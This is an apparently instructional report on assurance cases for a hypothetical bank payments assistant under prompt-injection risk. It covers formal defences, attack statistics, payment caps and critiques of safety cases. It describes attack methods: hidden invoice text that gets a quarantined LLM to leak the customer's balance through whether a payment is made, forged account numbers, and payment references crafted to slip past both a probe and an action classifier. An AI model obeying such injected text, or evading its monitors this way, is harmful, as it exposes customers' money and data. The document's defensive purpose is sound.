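Relative security does not measure whether the agent remains useful. A monitor that refuses every request satisfies it trivially, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and is just as useless. The bank has to measure separately whether customers get what they asked for.

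### What the theorem leaves out

For a bank, the theorem's most serious omission is hijacking without a leak. An injected payment of €200 to a stranger need not reveal any secret, so the theorem does not cover it and does not support the limits in Goal 1.2. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) partly fills this gap by proving that the same kind of fence also gives relative forms of integrity and robustness against injected calls. But the result does not cover a quarantined model's answers, because refusing injected calls does not stop a false answer from reaching a planned call. In the case of the plumber's invoice, the payment is planned and only the account number is false.

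Dongol also excludes side channels and agents whose model chooses every call. Many current agents work this way, choosing each step after seeing the last result. They have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The bank would have to rebuild the assistant around fixed plans before it could use the theorem.

### How the proof enters the case

Summaries of past transactions are the best place for the bank to start, because they need no tools after the first read. The proof could support part of Goal 1.5, which says that reading records and showing answers cannot send data outside the bank:

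- Goal 1.5.1, under Goal 1.5: While the assistant summarises transactions, no injected tool call tells an attacker anything about the customer that the summary task would not reveal anyway.
- Context 6, attached to Goal 1.5.1: The software fixes the steps of the summary in advance and fetches all the transactions in one read. At that read, the monitor revokes every tool the model could call. It restores them only in a new session.
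- Strategy 5, under Goal 1.5.1: Apply the fence theorem, and argue that the assistant meets each of its conditions.
- Goal 1.5.2, under Strategy 5: The theorem follows from its stated conditions.
- Solution 1.5.2: The Isabelle files, which the bank's reviewers have run again themselves.

Dongol lists seven assumptions about the software around the model. A false one would make the proof irrelevant to the real assistant, so the bank should turn each into a goal under Strategy 5, with its own evidence:

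| Goal | What has to be true | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5.3 Trusted execution | Ordinary code runs the fixed steps, and the model cannot skip or change them | Code review |
| 1.5.4 Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | Review of access rights; tests with simultaneous calls |
| 1.5.5 Mediated reads | No untrusted text reaches the model before the monitor has allowed the read | Logs of everything the model receives, from the first token |
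| 1.5.6 Silent denials | A refused call has no effect that a stranger can see | Tests of refused calls, including any automatic notices |
| 1.5.7 Limited observation | Strangers cannot observe the monitor's state or the assistant's internal steps | Tests that showing an answer loads nothing from outside the bank |
| 1.5.8 Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | Tests that plant a harmless phrase and look for it later |
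| 1.5.9 Trusted channels | Strangers cannot write to any source that the software labels as trusted | A list of all data fields and everyone who can write to each |

Goal 1.5.9 may be the hardest to support, although it looks like paperwork. A bank's engineers might trust the name on a transaction because it comes from the bank's own database, even though the sender may have typed it. Text pasted into the chat raises the same problem. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. The bank's software should treat it as untrusted, so that a forgotten label inconveniences a customer rather than losing them money.

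Goal 1.5.8 is currently false for the assistant because its saved notes persist between sessions. The bank could delete the notes, or it could treat loading one as an untrusted read, which would raise the fence again.

The theorem's restrictions on the model also need a goal. A real LLM sees the customer's data, so it might use the balance to decide when to obey. Dongol leaves such models to future work, and the bank can hardly show that a model it bought never does this. The bank should mark that goal as undeveloped, so Goal 1.5.1 lacks full support even if all seven goals in the table hold.

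### Where the designs struggle

A fence works for summarising documents but not for paying invoices, because it would remove the payment tool when the customer needs it. Banking is an unusually difficult setting for these defences because the agent's next step often depends on what it reads. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks.

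The bank can reduce how much the invoice affects the payment. It can take the account number from the saved payees, extract the invoice number with ordinary code, and have the payment service cap the amount. The invoice then affects only how much a known plumber receives, up to €250. For a new plumber, the customer has to confirm the account number because the assistant has no other trustworthy source.

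Each such question also takes some of the customer's attention. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval, and that attack success fell to zero when a human reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. A bank customer approving a payment in a hurry may be less thorough than that reviewer. If the bank asks only when an account number is new, the questions will at least be rare enough for the customer to take them seriously.

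System design and formal proof mostly cannot rule out misleading summaries. CaMeL, Progent and PACT do not cover harm done by text alone, and Costa and colleagues note that an email could still make FIDES's isolated LLM produce an empty summary. The fence theorem does not establish whether a summary is true. The bank can reduce the problem by using ordinary code to calculate the totals and to display payment references as quotations, separate from the assistant's own words. The assurance case has to rely on Goal 2 and its attack tests for whatever the LLM still writes.

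Leaks through side channels are harder to detect. Suppose the assistant's plan asks the quarantined LLM whether the customer can afford a €1 invoice, and gives it both the invoice and the customer's balance. Hidden text in the invoice tells the LLM to say yes only if the balance is above €10,000. The attacker, who issued the invoice, learns whether the balance is above that amount by seeing whether the payment arrives. The payment itself contains no secret, so a check on the labels of its contents finds nothing wrong.

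One of Dongol's leaking examples has the same structure. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to close this channel by also labelling values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet modelled it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two other working side channels against their own system. FIDES does not block such leaks either. Costa and colleagues judged that blocking them would essentially mean forbidding any call with publicly visible effects once the agent has read something secret. Under that rule, for example, an assistant could not pay a bill after checking the balance.

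The bank can close this channel by using ordinary code to compare the balance with the amount due. The plumber might still infer from an unpaid invoice that the customer is short of money, but that would be true even with an assistant that never obeyed a stranger.

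## How can the remaining risk be bounded?

Some attacks on the bank's payments assistant will succeed however carefully the bank designs it. To support Goal 0, the claim that the resulting harm stays within the risk committee's yearly limits, the bank has to bound that harm. The strongest bounds come from a hard limit on how much money the assistant can move, because the limit applies whatever the attacker writes. Bounds based on clean test results are the weakest, since they hold only if real attackers resemble the testers.

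### No successes in 129 scenarios

With its safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. A true success rate of zero would explain that result, but so would a low rate and some luck. Suppose an attacker can succeed in a share p of all scenarios of this kind. The chance that n randomly chosen scenarios all come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

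1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 129 scenarios it gives 3/129, or about 2.3%.

The testers made ten attempts in each scenario, 1,290 in all, and 3/1,290 is only 0.23%. But this lower figure holds only if the attempts were independent, and the same tests suggest that they were not. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. Instead, the successes were concentrated in 11. Ten attempts in one scenario therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent attempts would, and the bank should use 2.3%.

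The bank can also use the rule to work out how large a test it needs. The outside firm in Solution 2.1 attacks 60 scenarios, so even a clean report would support a share no lower than about 5% in Goal 2. To support 1%, the firm would need about 300 scenarios. More attempts in the same 60 scenarios would make the test harder to pass but would not lower this bound.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar example for a safety system. If the system handles 4,602 test demands without failing, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The example assumes that test demands occur with the same probabilities as in real use and that the testers notice every failure.

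Attackers break the first assumption by choosing inputs that the testers did not try. The 2.3% and 0.23% bounds therefore apply only to attacks like those in the sample, and a stronger attacker may succeed far more often.

The second assumption is doubtful whenever an LLM judges the results. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge flagged the response ten times in a row. When they made the judge's verdicts more random, the measured success rate of one unchanged attack fell from 86% to 32%. The size of this effect is uncertain because some of their test sets had only ten prompts. Still, a confidence bound does not account for this kind of error. If a judge detects only half of all successful attacks, finding none in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 4.6%. Anthropic's browser tests avoided the problem by using a program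 to check for success, but the bank has no such program for misleading answers.

### What happens after fifteen attempts?

Since an attacker can keep sending payment references, the bank also needs to know how the risk grows with the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time in one attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate within 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, but Anthropic observed 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time in one attempt and 20.0% within 15, while independence predicts about 38%.

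The likely reason, as with Opus 4.5, is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose the attacker has no chance in 97 of 100 scenarios and a 1 in 15 chance per attempt in the other three. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance in each of the three weak scenarios, or 1.9% averaged over all 100. The formula for independent attempts overestimates this figure because it assumes a 0.2% chance per attempt in every scenario.

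Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this idea into a forecast. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker makes N attempts and needs only one to work. Feng and colleagues give each harmful request its own success probability θ per attempt, and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests that still resist after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ over that curve. For large N this is approximately:

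share still resisting ≈ C × N^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the resisting share to about 40% of its previous value.

To fit the curve, testers try each request a modest number of times and count the successes. Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests this way, using three kinds of jailbreak, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

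A simpler method, which used each request's observed rate as its true rate, missed by 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it assumes that a request that resisted 100 attempts will resist every later one. In one case it predicted 77% and the Beta model predicted 89%, when the true figure was 93%. The bank will therefore underestimate the effect of repeated attempts if it assumes that every unbroken scenario is unbreakable, and overestimate it if it applies one average rate to every scenario.

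A ranking of attacks based on single attempts can also be wrong. Against one model, an attack that only changed letters and capitals at random did worse than a specially trained attacker on the first attempt, but better within 15 attempts.

The bank can't get a useful long-range forecast from the published figures for Opus 5. A Beta curve fitted to success rates of 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within 15 gives about 14% within the 5,000 attempts that €100 buys. But both inputs are rounded, and other values that round to the same figures give results from about 10% to almost 40%. The bank would need the number of successes in each scenario, preferably from its own tests.

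Even then, the model assumes that attempts on the same request are independent, meaning that the attacker learns nothing from one to the next. Feng and colleagues tested it only on jailbreaks. A forecast from early attempts would also miss the late breakthroughs that adaptive attackers sometimes make.

### Very low failure rates

Testing until the bound is tiny can take too long to be a practical way for the bank to avoid these difficulties. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

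Fixing faults along the way does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed a program's faults one by one. They estimated that reaching the target would have required removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limits of the state of the art. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, later described the reliability that engineers can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest".

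Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which is that testers may be able to support a very low failure rate if a system receives inputs rarely and each one can be checked quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing in the aircraft example would take 1.3 years. The bank's payment service is ordinary code that can process thousands of simulated requests per second, so billions of tests are possible. These would show that the service rarely mishandles requests like the simulated ones, but not that it has no flaw for an attacker to find.

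The assistant's LLM is much slower and more expensive to test. To support a claim that fewer than one in a million attacks succeed, the bank would need three million independent attempts with no successes. At a hypothetical price of five cents each, these would cost €150,000, and the bank would have to repeat them for every new model. The result would still apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

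### Doubt about the claim itself

An engineer may have reasons other than tests to believe that a component rarely fails, such as a simple design or a careful review. But those reasons might be wrong, and the risk estimate should account for that possibility.

Bishop and colleagues derive a cautious way to do this. Let y be the claimed limit on the probability of failure, and let x be the expert's doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false. The expert says nothing else, so they assume the worst in both cases:

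- With probability 1 − x, the claim is true. The failure probability is then at most y.
- With probability x, the claim is false. The component might then fail every time, so the failure probability is at most 1.

The overall probability of failure is therefore at most (1 − x) × y + x × 1, which equals x + y − xy.

In practice, doubt makes up most of this sum. If the bank is 95% confident that an attack gets past the payment limit less than once in 100,000 tries, the bound is 0.05 + 0.00001 − 0.0000005, or about 5%. A claim of one in a billion with the same confidence would also give about 5%. To support a bound of one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident in that claim. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and consider it too conservative to be useful by itself.

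Operation without failures can reduce the doubt. Suppose an expert is initially 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. The conservative bound is then about 1 in 95, but it falls to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. These demands have to be representative, however, and a year without a successful injection might only mean that no competent attacker tried.

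Bishop and colleagues suggest that an expert may find it easier to believe that a very simple system has no faults than that a complex one has faults but almost never fails. For the bank, a claim that there are no faults is much more valuable. If the code that enforces the payment limit has no flaw, an attacker cannot find one, however many attempts they make. The remaining risk is the chance that the code has a flaw, which does not grow with the number of attempts.

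Doubts also accumulate across an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares adding the doubts, which is the cautious method, with multiplying the confidences. Goal 1 rests on five smaller goals. If the bank is 95% confident in each, adding the doubts leaves 75% confidence in Goal 1, and multiplying the confidences leaves 77%. To reach 95% confidence in Goal 1 by the cautious method, the bank would need 99% in each of the five, before counting any doubt about Assumption 1.

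Experience supports such doubts. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where such analyses were badly wrong.

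That 2024 paper also shows how to make the bound less severe. If engineers can show that the failure probability cannot exceed q even when the main claim is false, q replaces the 1 in the calculation. With 99% confidence in a claim of one in a billion and a worst case of one in 1,000, the bound is about one in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so engineers can lower the bound more by limiting the worst case than by making the main claim more ambitious.

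Something similar happened when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The plant needed a software protection system that failed at most once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence showed that it did. The reviewers reassessed the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the software, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware system behind it. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later tests supported it.

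### When can failure rates be multiplied?

The bank has several layers of defence, much as the reactor had two protection systems. The probability that two layers both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails on the attacks that got past the first. That second probability could be anything up to 100%, so without further evidence the bank knows only that the combined failure rate is no higher than the lower of the two layers' individual failure rates.

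In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same missile defence program without discussing it with each other, then ran every version on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent.

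Some of the students made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that they studied only one application, and that several versions may still be better than one.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 accepted versions used different agents, models and programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

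The figures from Ron and colleagues also show how misleading it would have been to multiply failure rates. If failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed less than once in a million cases. Voting did help, reducing failures to about a third, but the benefit was hundreds of times smaller than multiplication would have suggested.

Those test cases were random, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that defeat every layer, so shared weaknesses matter even more. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 says that the two layers of auto mode "fail independently", because probes check the text coming in and a classifier checks the actions going out. Checking at different points is sensible, since an attack has to get past both, but it does not make the failures statistically independent. A payment reference that reads like a routine note from the bank may get past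 the probe, and the classifier may then pass the resulting payment as routine.

The card's figures show that a layer's value depends on what it is combined with. In the coding tests, about a third of the successful attempts on Opus 5 remained with the probes on. For another model, Mythos 5, the success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, so about nine in ten remained, and the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. For Opus 5 using a computer, that number stayed at 1 out of 14 with probes.

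The rise for Mythos 5 is probably chance, because responses vary between runs and the totals are small. But an attacker who needs only one success per scenario did not benefit from the fall in the average. The bank should therefore test its layers together and use the combined result, as Solution 2.1 does by keeping all filters active.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is justified only if the first failure does not make the second more likely. The bank should check this even for failures that seem unrelated. Suppose one alarm in 50 goes unanswered on average. An attacker who strikes on Christmas Eve, when fewer staff are working, will face a higher rate of unanswered alarms. It is safer to assume the model is already hijacked and count only the chance that the payment limit fails.

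### Limiting the loss

So far the bank has tried to bound how often attacks succeed. To estimate the loss, it also has to multiply that rate by the number of attempts and the cost of each success. Suppose it expects 10,000 attempts a year, each of which would cost €500 if it worked, because the attacker takes the €250 limit on two successive days. The two bounds from the browser tests then give:

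- At 0.23%: 10,000 × 0.0023 × €500 = €11,500 a year.
- At 2.3%: 10,000 × 0.023 × €500 = €115,000 a year.

The tenfold difference comes entirely from whether the ten attempts in each scenario were independent. The bank would also be using rates measured on a different product. The attacker, not the bank, chooses the number of attempts. At the lower rate, an attempt that costs two cents brings in €1.15 on average, so an attacker would have good reason to make far more than 10,000.

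A hard cap works differently. Suppose the risk committee lowers the limit on all unconfirmed payments in Context 3 from €100,000 to €20,000 in any 24 hours. Suppose also that the bank's exercises show that staff notice and stop an attack within two days, which is slower than Goal 3.1 claims. One episode can then cost at most 2 × €20,000 = €40,000, whatever the success rate:

| Situation | Estimate at 0.23% | Estimate at 2.3% | Cap per episode |
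|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 attempts | €11,500 | €115,000 | €40,000 |
| 1,000,000 attempts | €1.15 million | €11.5 million | €40,000 |
| 10,000 attempts with a text that always works | €5 million (the rates no longer apply) | €5 million (the rates no longer apply) | €40,000 |

The cap is higher than the most optimistic estimate, but it depends on the payment service and the staff who watch it, not on how many attempts the attacker makes or how good they are.

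If the limit reset at midnight, a 48-hour attack could span three calendar days and take €60,000. A limit on "any 24 hours" prevents this, provided that the 48 hours include the time needed to switch off the payment tool.

The cap also covers only one episode, while Goal 0 covers a whole year. If the committee will accept losses of €200,000 a year, the bank can adopt a rule to switch the payment tool off for the rest of the year once losses exceed €160,000. While the tool is still on, one more episode could then not take the total above the limit.

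Detection is the weaker half of this argument. An attacker who took the full €20,000 every day without being noticed would have €7.3 million after a year. One who took €500 a day would be harder to spot and would still have €182,500. Forged invoices are especially likely to go unnoticed, and the part of Goal 3 that covers them has no evidence yet. The daily limit is the bank's only protection against losses that nobody notices.

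The payment service might also have a flaw. Suppose the committee is 99% confident in the €40,000 cap and thinks that a flaw could cost €10 million. Replacing probabilities with euros in the 2024 formula gives a bound on the expected loss per episode:

0.99 × €40,000 + 0.01 × €10,000,000 = €139,600

Halving the daily limit would reduce the bound only to €119,800, because most of it comes from the 1% doubt. The bank could do better by passing the assistant's unconfirmed payments through a separate account that never holds more than €200,000. This account would back up the daily limit, as the simple hardware did for the main protection system at Sizewell B. If the account's limit holds even when the daily limit fails, the bound falls to €41,600.

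### Harms that no refund can repair

A cap on payments works because the bank can count money and refund it. The bank cannot undo a leak of a customer's balance, medical bills or home address. It also cannot measure the damage reliably, which may come months later in a form that nobody can trace to the leak. Gray Swan's benchmark treats data theft, data destruction, system takeover and unintended payments as irreversible harms.

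The bank can still limit how many people a leak affects. If each session of the assistant can read only one customer's records, an injection that succeeds in one session exposes one customer. But Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public page or in a shared document can affect every agent that reads it. The same applies to an invoice that a fraudster emails to 100,000 customers. A daily limit on the number of customers affected would help only if the software could recognise a leak, in which case it would block the leak anyway.

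The loss from misleading answers has no natural cap either. A customer who believes a false warning in the bank's app may confirm a transfer of their life savings, and confirmed payments do not count towards the limits in Context 3.

For harms like these, the bank can either accept the attack success rate measured in tests, despite its weaknesses, or remove the ability that makes the harm possible. For example, if the assistant never has the customer's balance while it reads an invoice, no text in the invoice can make it reveal the balance.

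Regulators mostly leave the tolerable level of risk to the organisation, so the bank's risk committee has to set it. The principle in British safety law is that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". After the licensing of Sizewell B, members of an official study group suggested a companion principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Bishop and colleagues report that nobody had formally adopted it when they wrote, and that it was unclear how confident the regulator had needed to be to approve the reactor's software.

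The bank's committee should therefore write down two figures in Context 4: the loss it will tolerate and how confident it must be that losses will stay below that amount. The decision is fairly simple for stolen money, because the bank refunds the customer and bears the loss. When data leaks, customers bear most of the harm, and they have no seat on the committee. That is a reason to demand more confidence for leaks than for thefts, and to remove the assistant's access to data where the bank cannot reach that level of confidence.

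## Why might a well-written case still be wrong?

The risk committee has to judge the payments assistant from a document whose authors mostly want the bank to release the assistant. Critics of assurance cases argue that such authors tend to find the support they are looking for, and the critics' best-known example is a military aircraft.

### A safety case for an unsafe aircraft

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

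The Nimrod's safety case was completed about 18 months before the fire. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's findings that the case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

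In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated. These included the fatal risk that fuel could reach very hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression system. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed.

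The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. If everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, an open hazard looks like unfinished paperwork. A bank could easily make the same assumption about an assistant that has run for a year without a known theft.

A well-written case might still be wrong because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes. Haddon-Cave warned that GSN can encourage this bias, because the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support. Goal 1 states such a conclusion.

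Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the 1986 experiment on independently written programs, studied safety cases after advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the resulting paper, argues against adopting them as a system of regulation in the United States. In *NYTimes* (2014), a post to an engineers' mailing list about a newspaper article, Leveson summarised the objections, writing that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect and that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors.

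Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". The inquiry recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with the help of front-line staff, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would assume safety from the start. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) responds to Leveson by saying that a good case also examines why the system may be unsafe. This is sound advice, but authors may not manage to follow it. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias. A better response would be a method that makes authors look for faults even when they expect none.

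### Building a case to be attacked

Eliminative argumentation is such a method. The author lists specific reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and gains confidence by removing them one at a time. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason why an item of evidence might be unreliable.
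- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, so that the conclusion could be false even if everything offered in its support is true.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) build the search for defeaters into every step of a case. (They use "undercutting" for inadequate evidence, so a reviewer has to check which meaning an author intends.) They want the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one wherever possible. An argument that works through a list therefore also needs a claim, backed by evidence, that the list is complete. In the metal press example, the author would need evidence that the hazard list is complete and could no longer just assume it.

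Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they recommend, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) the probability if it is false. The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

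Suppose a filter passes a test that uses crude injections. A good filter would pass 99% of the time, but one that misses subtle attacks might still pass 90% of the time. The measure, which is the difference between these two rates divided by their sum, is then only 0.09/1.89, or about 0.05. If a good filter would pass an adaptive test 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, a pass would score 0.80. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough labels such as "low" and "high". Even a rough estimate would have shown the weakness of a crude test at bunq.

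They also suggest a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. At the bank, a second team would try to argue that an attacker can make the assistant exceed its limits. That team's members should gain nothing from the release.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that a case is incomplete until the people writing it have either defeated each defeater or consciously accepted it as a residual doubt. If the Nimrod team had followed this rule, nobody could have signed off the case while 40% of the risks lacked proper treatment.

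The rule does not help with a defeater that nobody writes down, and a biased author may list only the doubts that are easy to answer. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives reviewers a starting list compiled from published safety cases, but its value to users still needs testing.

### Four defeaters for the payments assistant

The following defeaters are as invented as the assistant, but each attacks a part of the bank's argument that could look finished:

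| Kind and target | Defeater | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: Goal 1.2, the payment service enforces the limits | The code compares amounts without converting currencies, so it lets through a payment of £250, which is worth more than €250 | Convert every amount to euros before the check, or refuse other currencies, and then repeat the tests |
| Undermining: Solution 2.1, the report of attack tests | The checking program read the simulated ledger before slow payments appeared there, and may have missed successful attacks | Make some payments on purpose, confirm that the program finds them all, and recheck the saved ledgers after the delay |
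| Undercutting: Strategy 3, the argument over each channel | Every channel stays within the stated rate by itself, but an attacker can choose between channels or combine them | Test an attacker who can write to all the channels, and compare that result with the rate in Goal 2 |
| Undermining: Solution 3.2, the drills for switching off the payment tool | The night staff knew when the drill would take place | Repeat the drills without warning |

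The third defeater is the easiest to miss because every test report could be accurate. Suppose the stated attack success rate is 5%, but attacks through each of the four channels succeed in a different 5% of scenarios. An attacker who can choose the channel then succeeds in 20% of scenarios. A payment reference and an invoice that each look harmless might also work together as an attack, which testing each channel separately would never reveal.

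The bank has to change the software to remove the currency defeater, because rewording Goal 1.2 cannot remove it. The main benefit of looking for defeaters early is that the bank still has time to make such changes.

### Scores that hide a missing argument

A committee with a long list of goals and doubts may want a single number for its confidence in the whole case. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, and *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities along a diagram. Six use related theories that separate disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one uses a weighted average.

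Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example, then looked for a similar argument where the method gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the twelve methods. The methods' inventors had mostly offered a single worked example with a plausible result, which is little evidence that a method is right in other cases.

Such a score can mislead if, for example, it is a simple average. Suppose the bank is 99% confident in four of the five goals under Goal 1, but has no confidence that the payment service enforces the limits. The average is 79%, although Goal 1 has lost its main support.

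Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems. They acknowledge that a counterexample does not prove a method useless, since the method might still do better on average than unaided judgement. Its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show that it does.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also give an example against relying on numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

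Bloomfield and Rushby's new method assigns probabilities only after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, so a high score cannot compensate for a missing argument. They show that their method withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but an experiment would provide stronger support.

They also no longer recommend two of their own earlier methods for general use. One multiplied the confidences, and the other added the doubts, as the bank did for the five goals under Goal 1. Both give very low confidence at the top of a large case, almost regardless of how good the argument is. Adding the doubts still makes sense for Goal 1, because all five goals have to hold and an attacker will look for one that doesn't. It makes less sense for two pieces of evidence that support the same goal. If the bank adds a code review to the tests of the payment limit, its confidence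 should rise, but multiplying the two confidences would lower it.

### Do assurance cases improve safety?

The evidence for assurance cases as a whole is no better than for these scores. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on whether safety cases do more good than other uses of the same money and effort. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

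Better studies would be difficult to run because companies rarely publish their cases, and few managers would pay for two versions of a safety programme so that researchers could compare them. Most other safety activities lack good evidence for the same reasons. But writing a case always costs money that could have paid for something else, and at worst it gives engineers an undeserved sense of safety.

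Leveson points out that industries with some of the best safety records, such as civil aviation, follow prescriptive rules instead of using safety cases. Britain's good workplace safety record began at least a century before safety cases. Leveson acknowledges that industries and countries differ in many other ways, so these comparisons cannot settle whether safety cases improve safety.

Prescriptive rules work best when regulators know which measures are effective. Attackers have broken most earlier defences that relied on filters or specially trained models. A supervisor could, however, require every bank to enforce a payment limit outside the model, and an inspector could check that more easily than a long argument. Misleading answers are harder to regulate this way because nobody knows which measures would be enough to prevent them. In an assurance case, the bank could at least set out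 what it has tried and what it still doesn't know.

### What AI developers borrowed

Developers of the most advanced AI models have adopted safety cases partly because nuclear and aviation engineers use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this precedent provides little support if the developers leave out the methods those engineers use to build safety cases. One published template, for example, includes the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and evidence for it, but no argument connecting the two. Another proposal gives the model's initial training a separate safety case, although decisions made during that training affect every later stage.

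Some of this work also considers only catastrophic harm, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal, counts as a hazard only when the damage reaches that size. In safety engineering, the developer records the hazard first and then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be.

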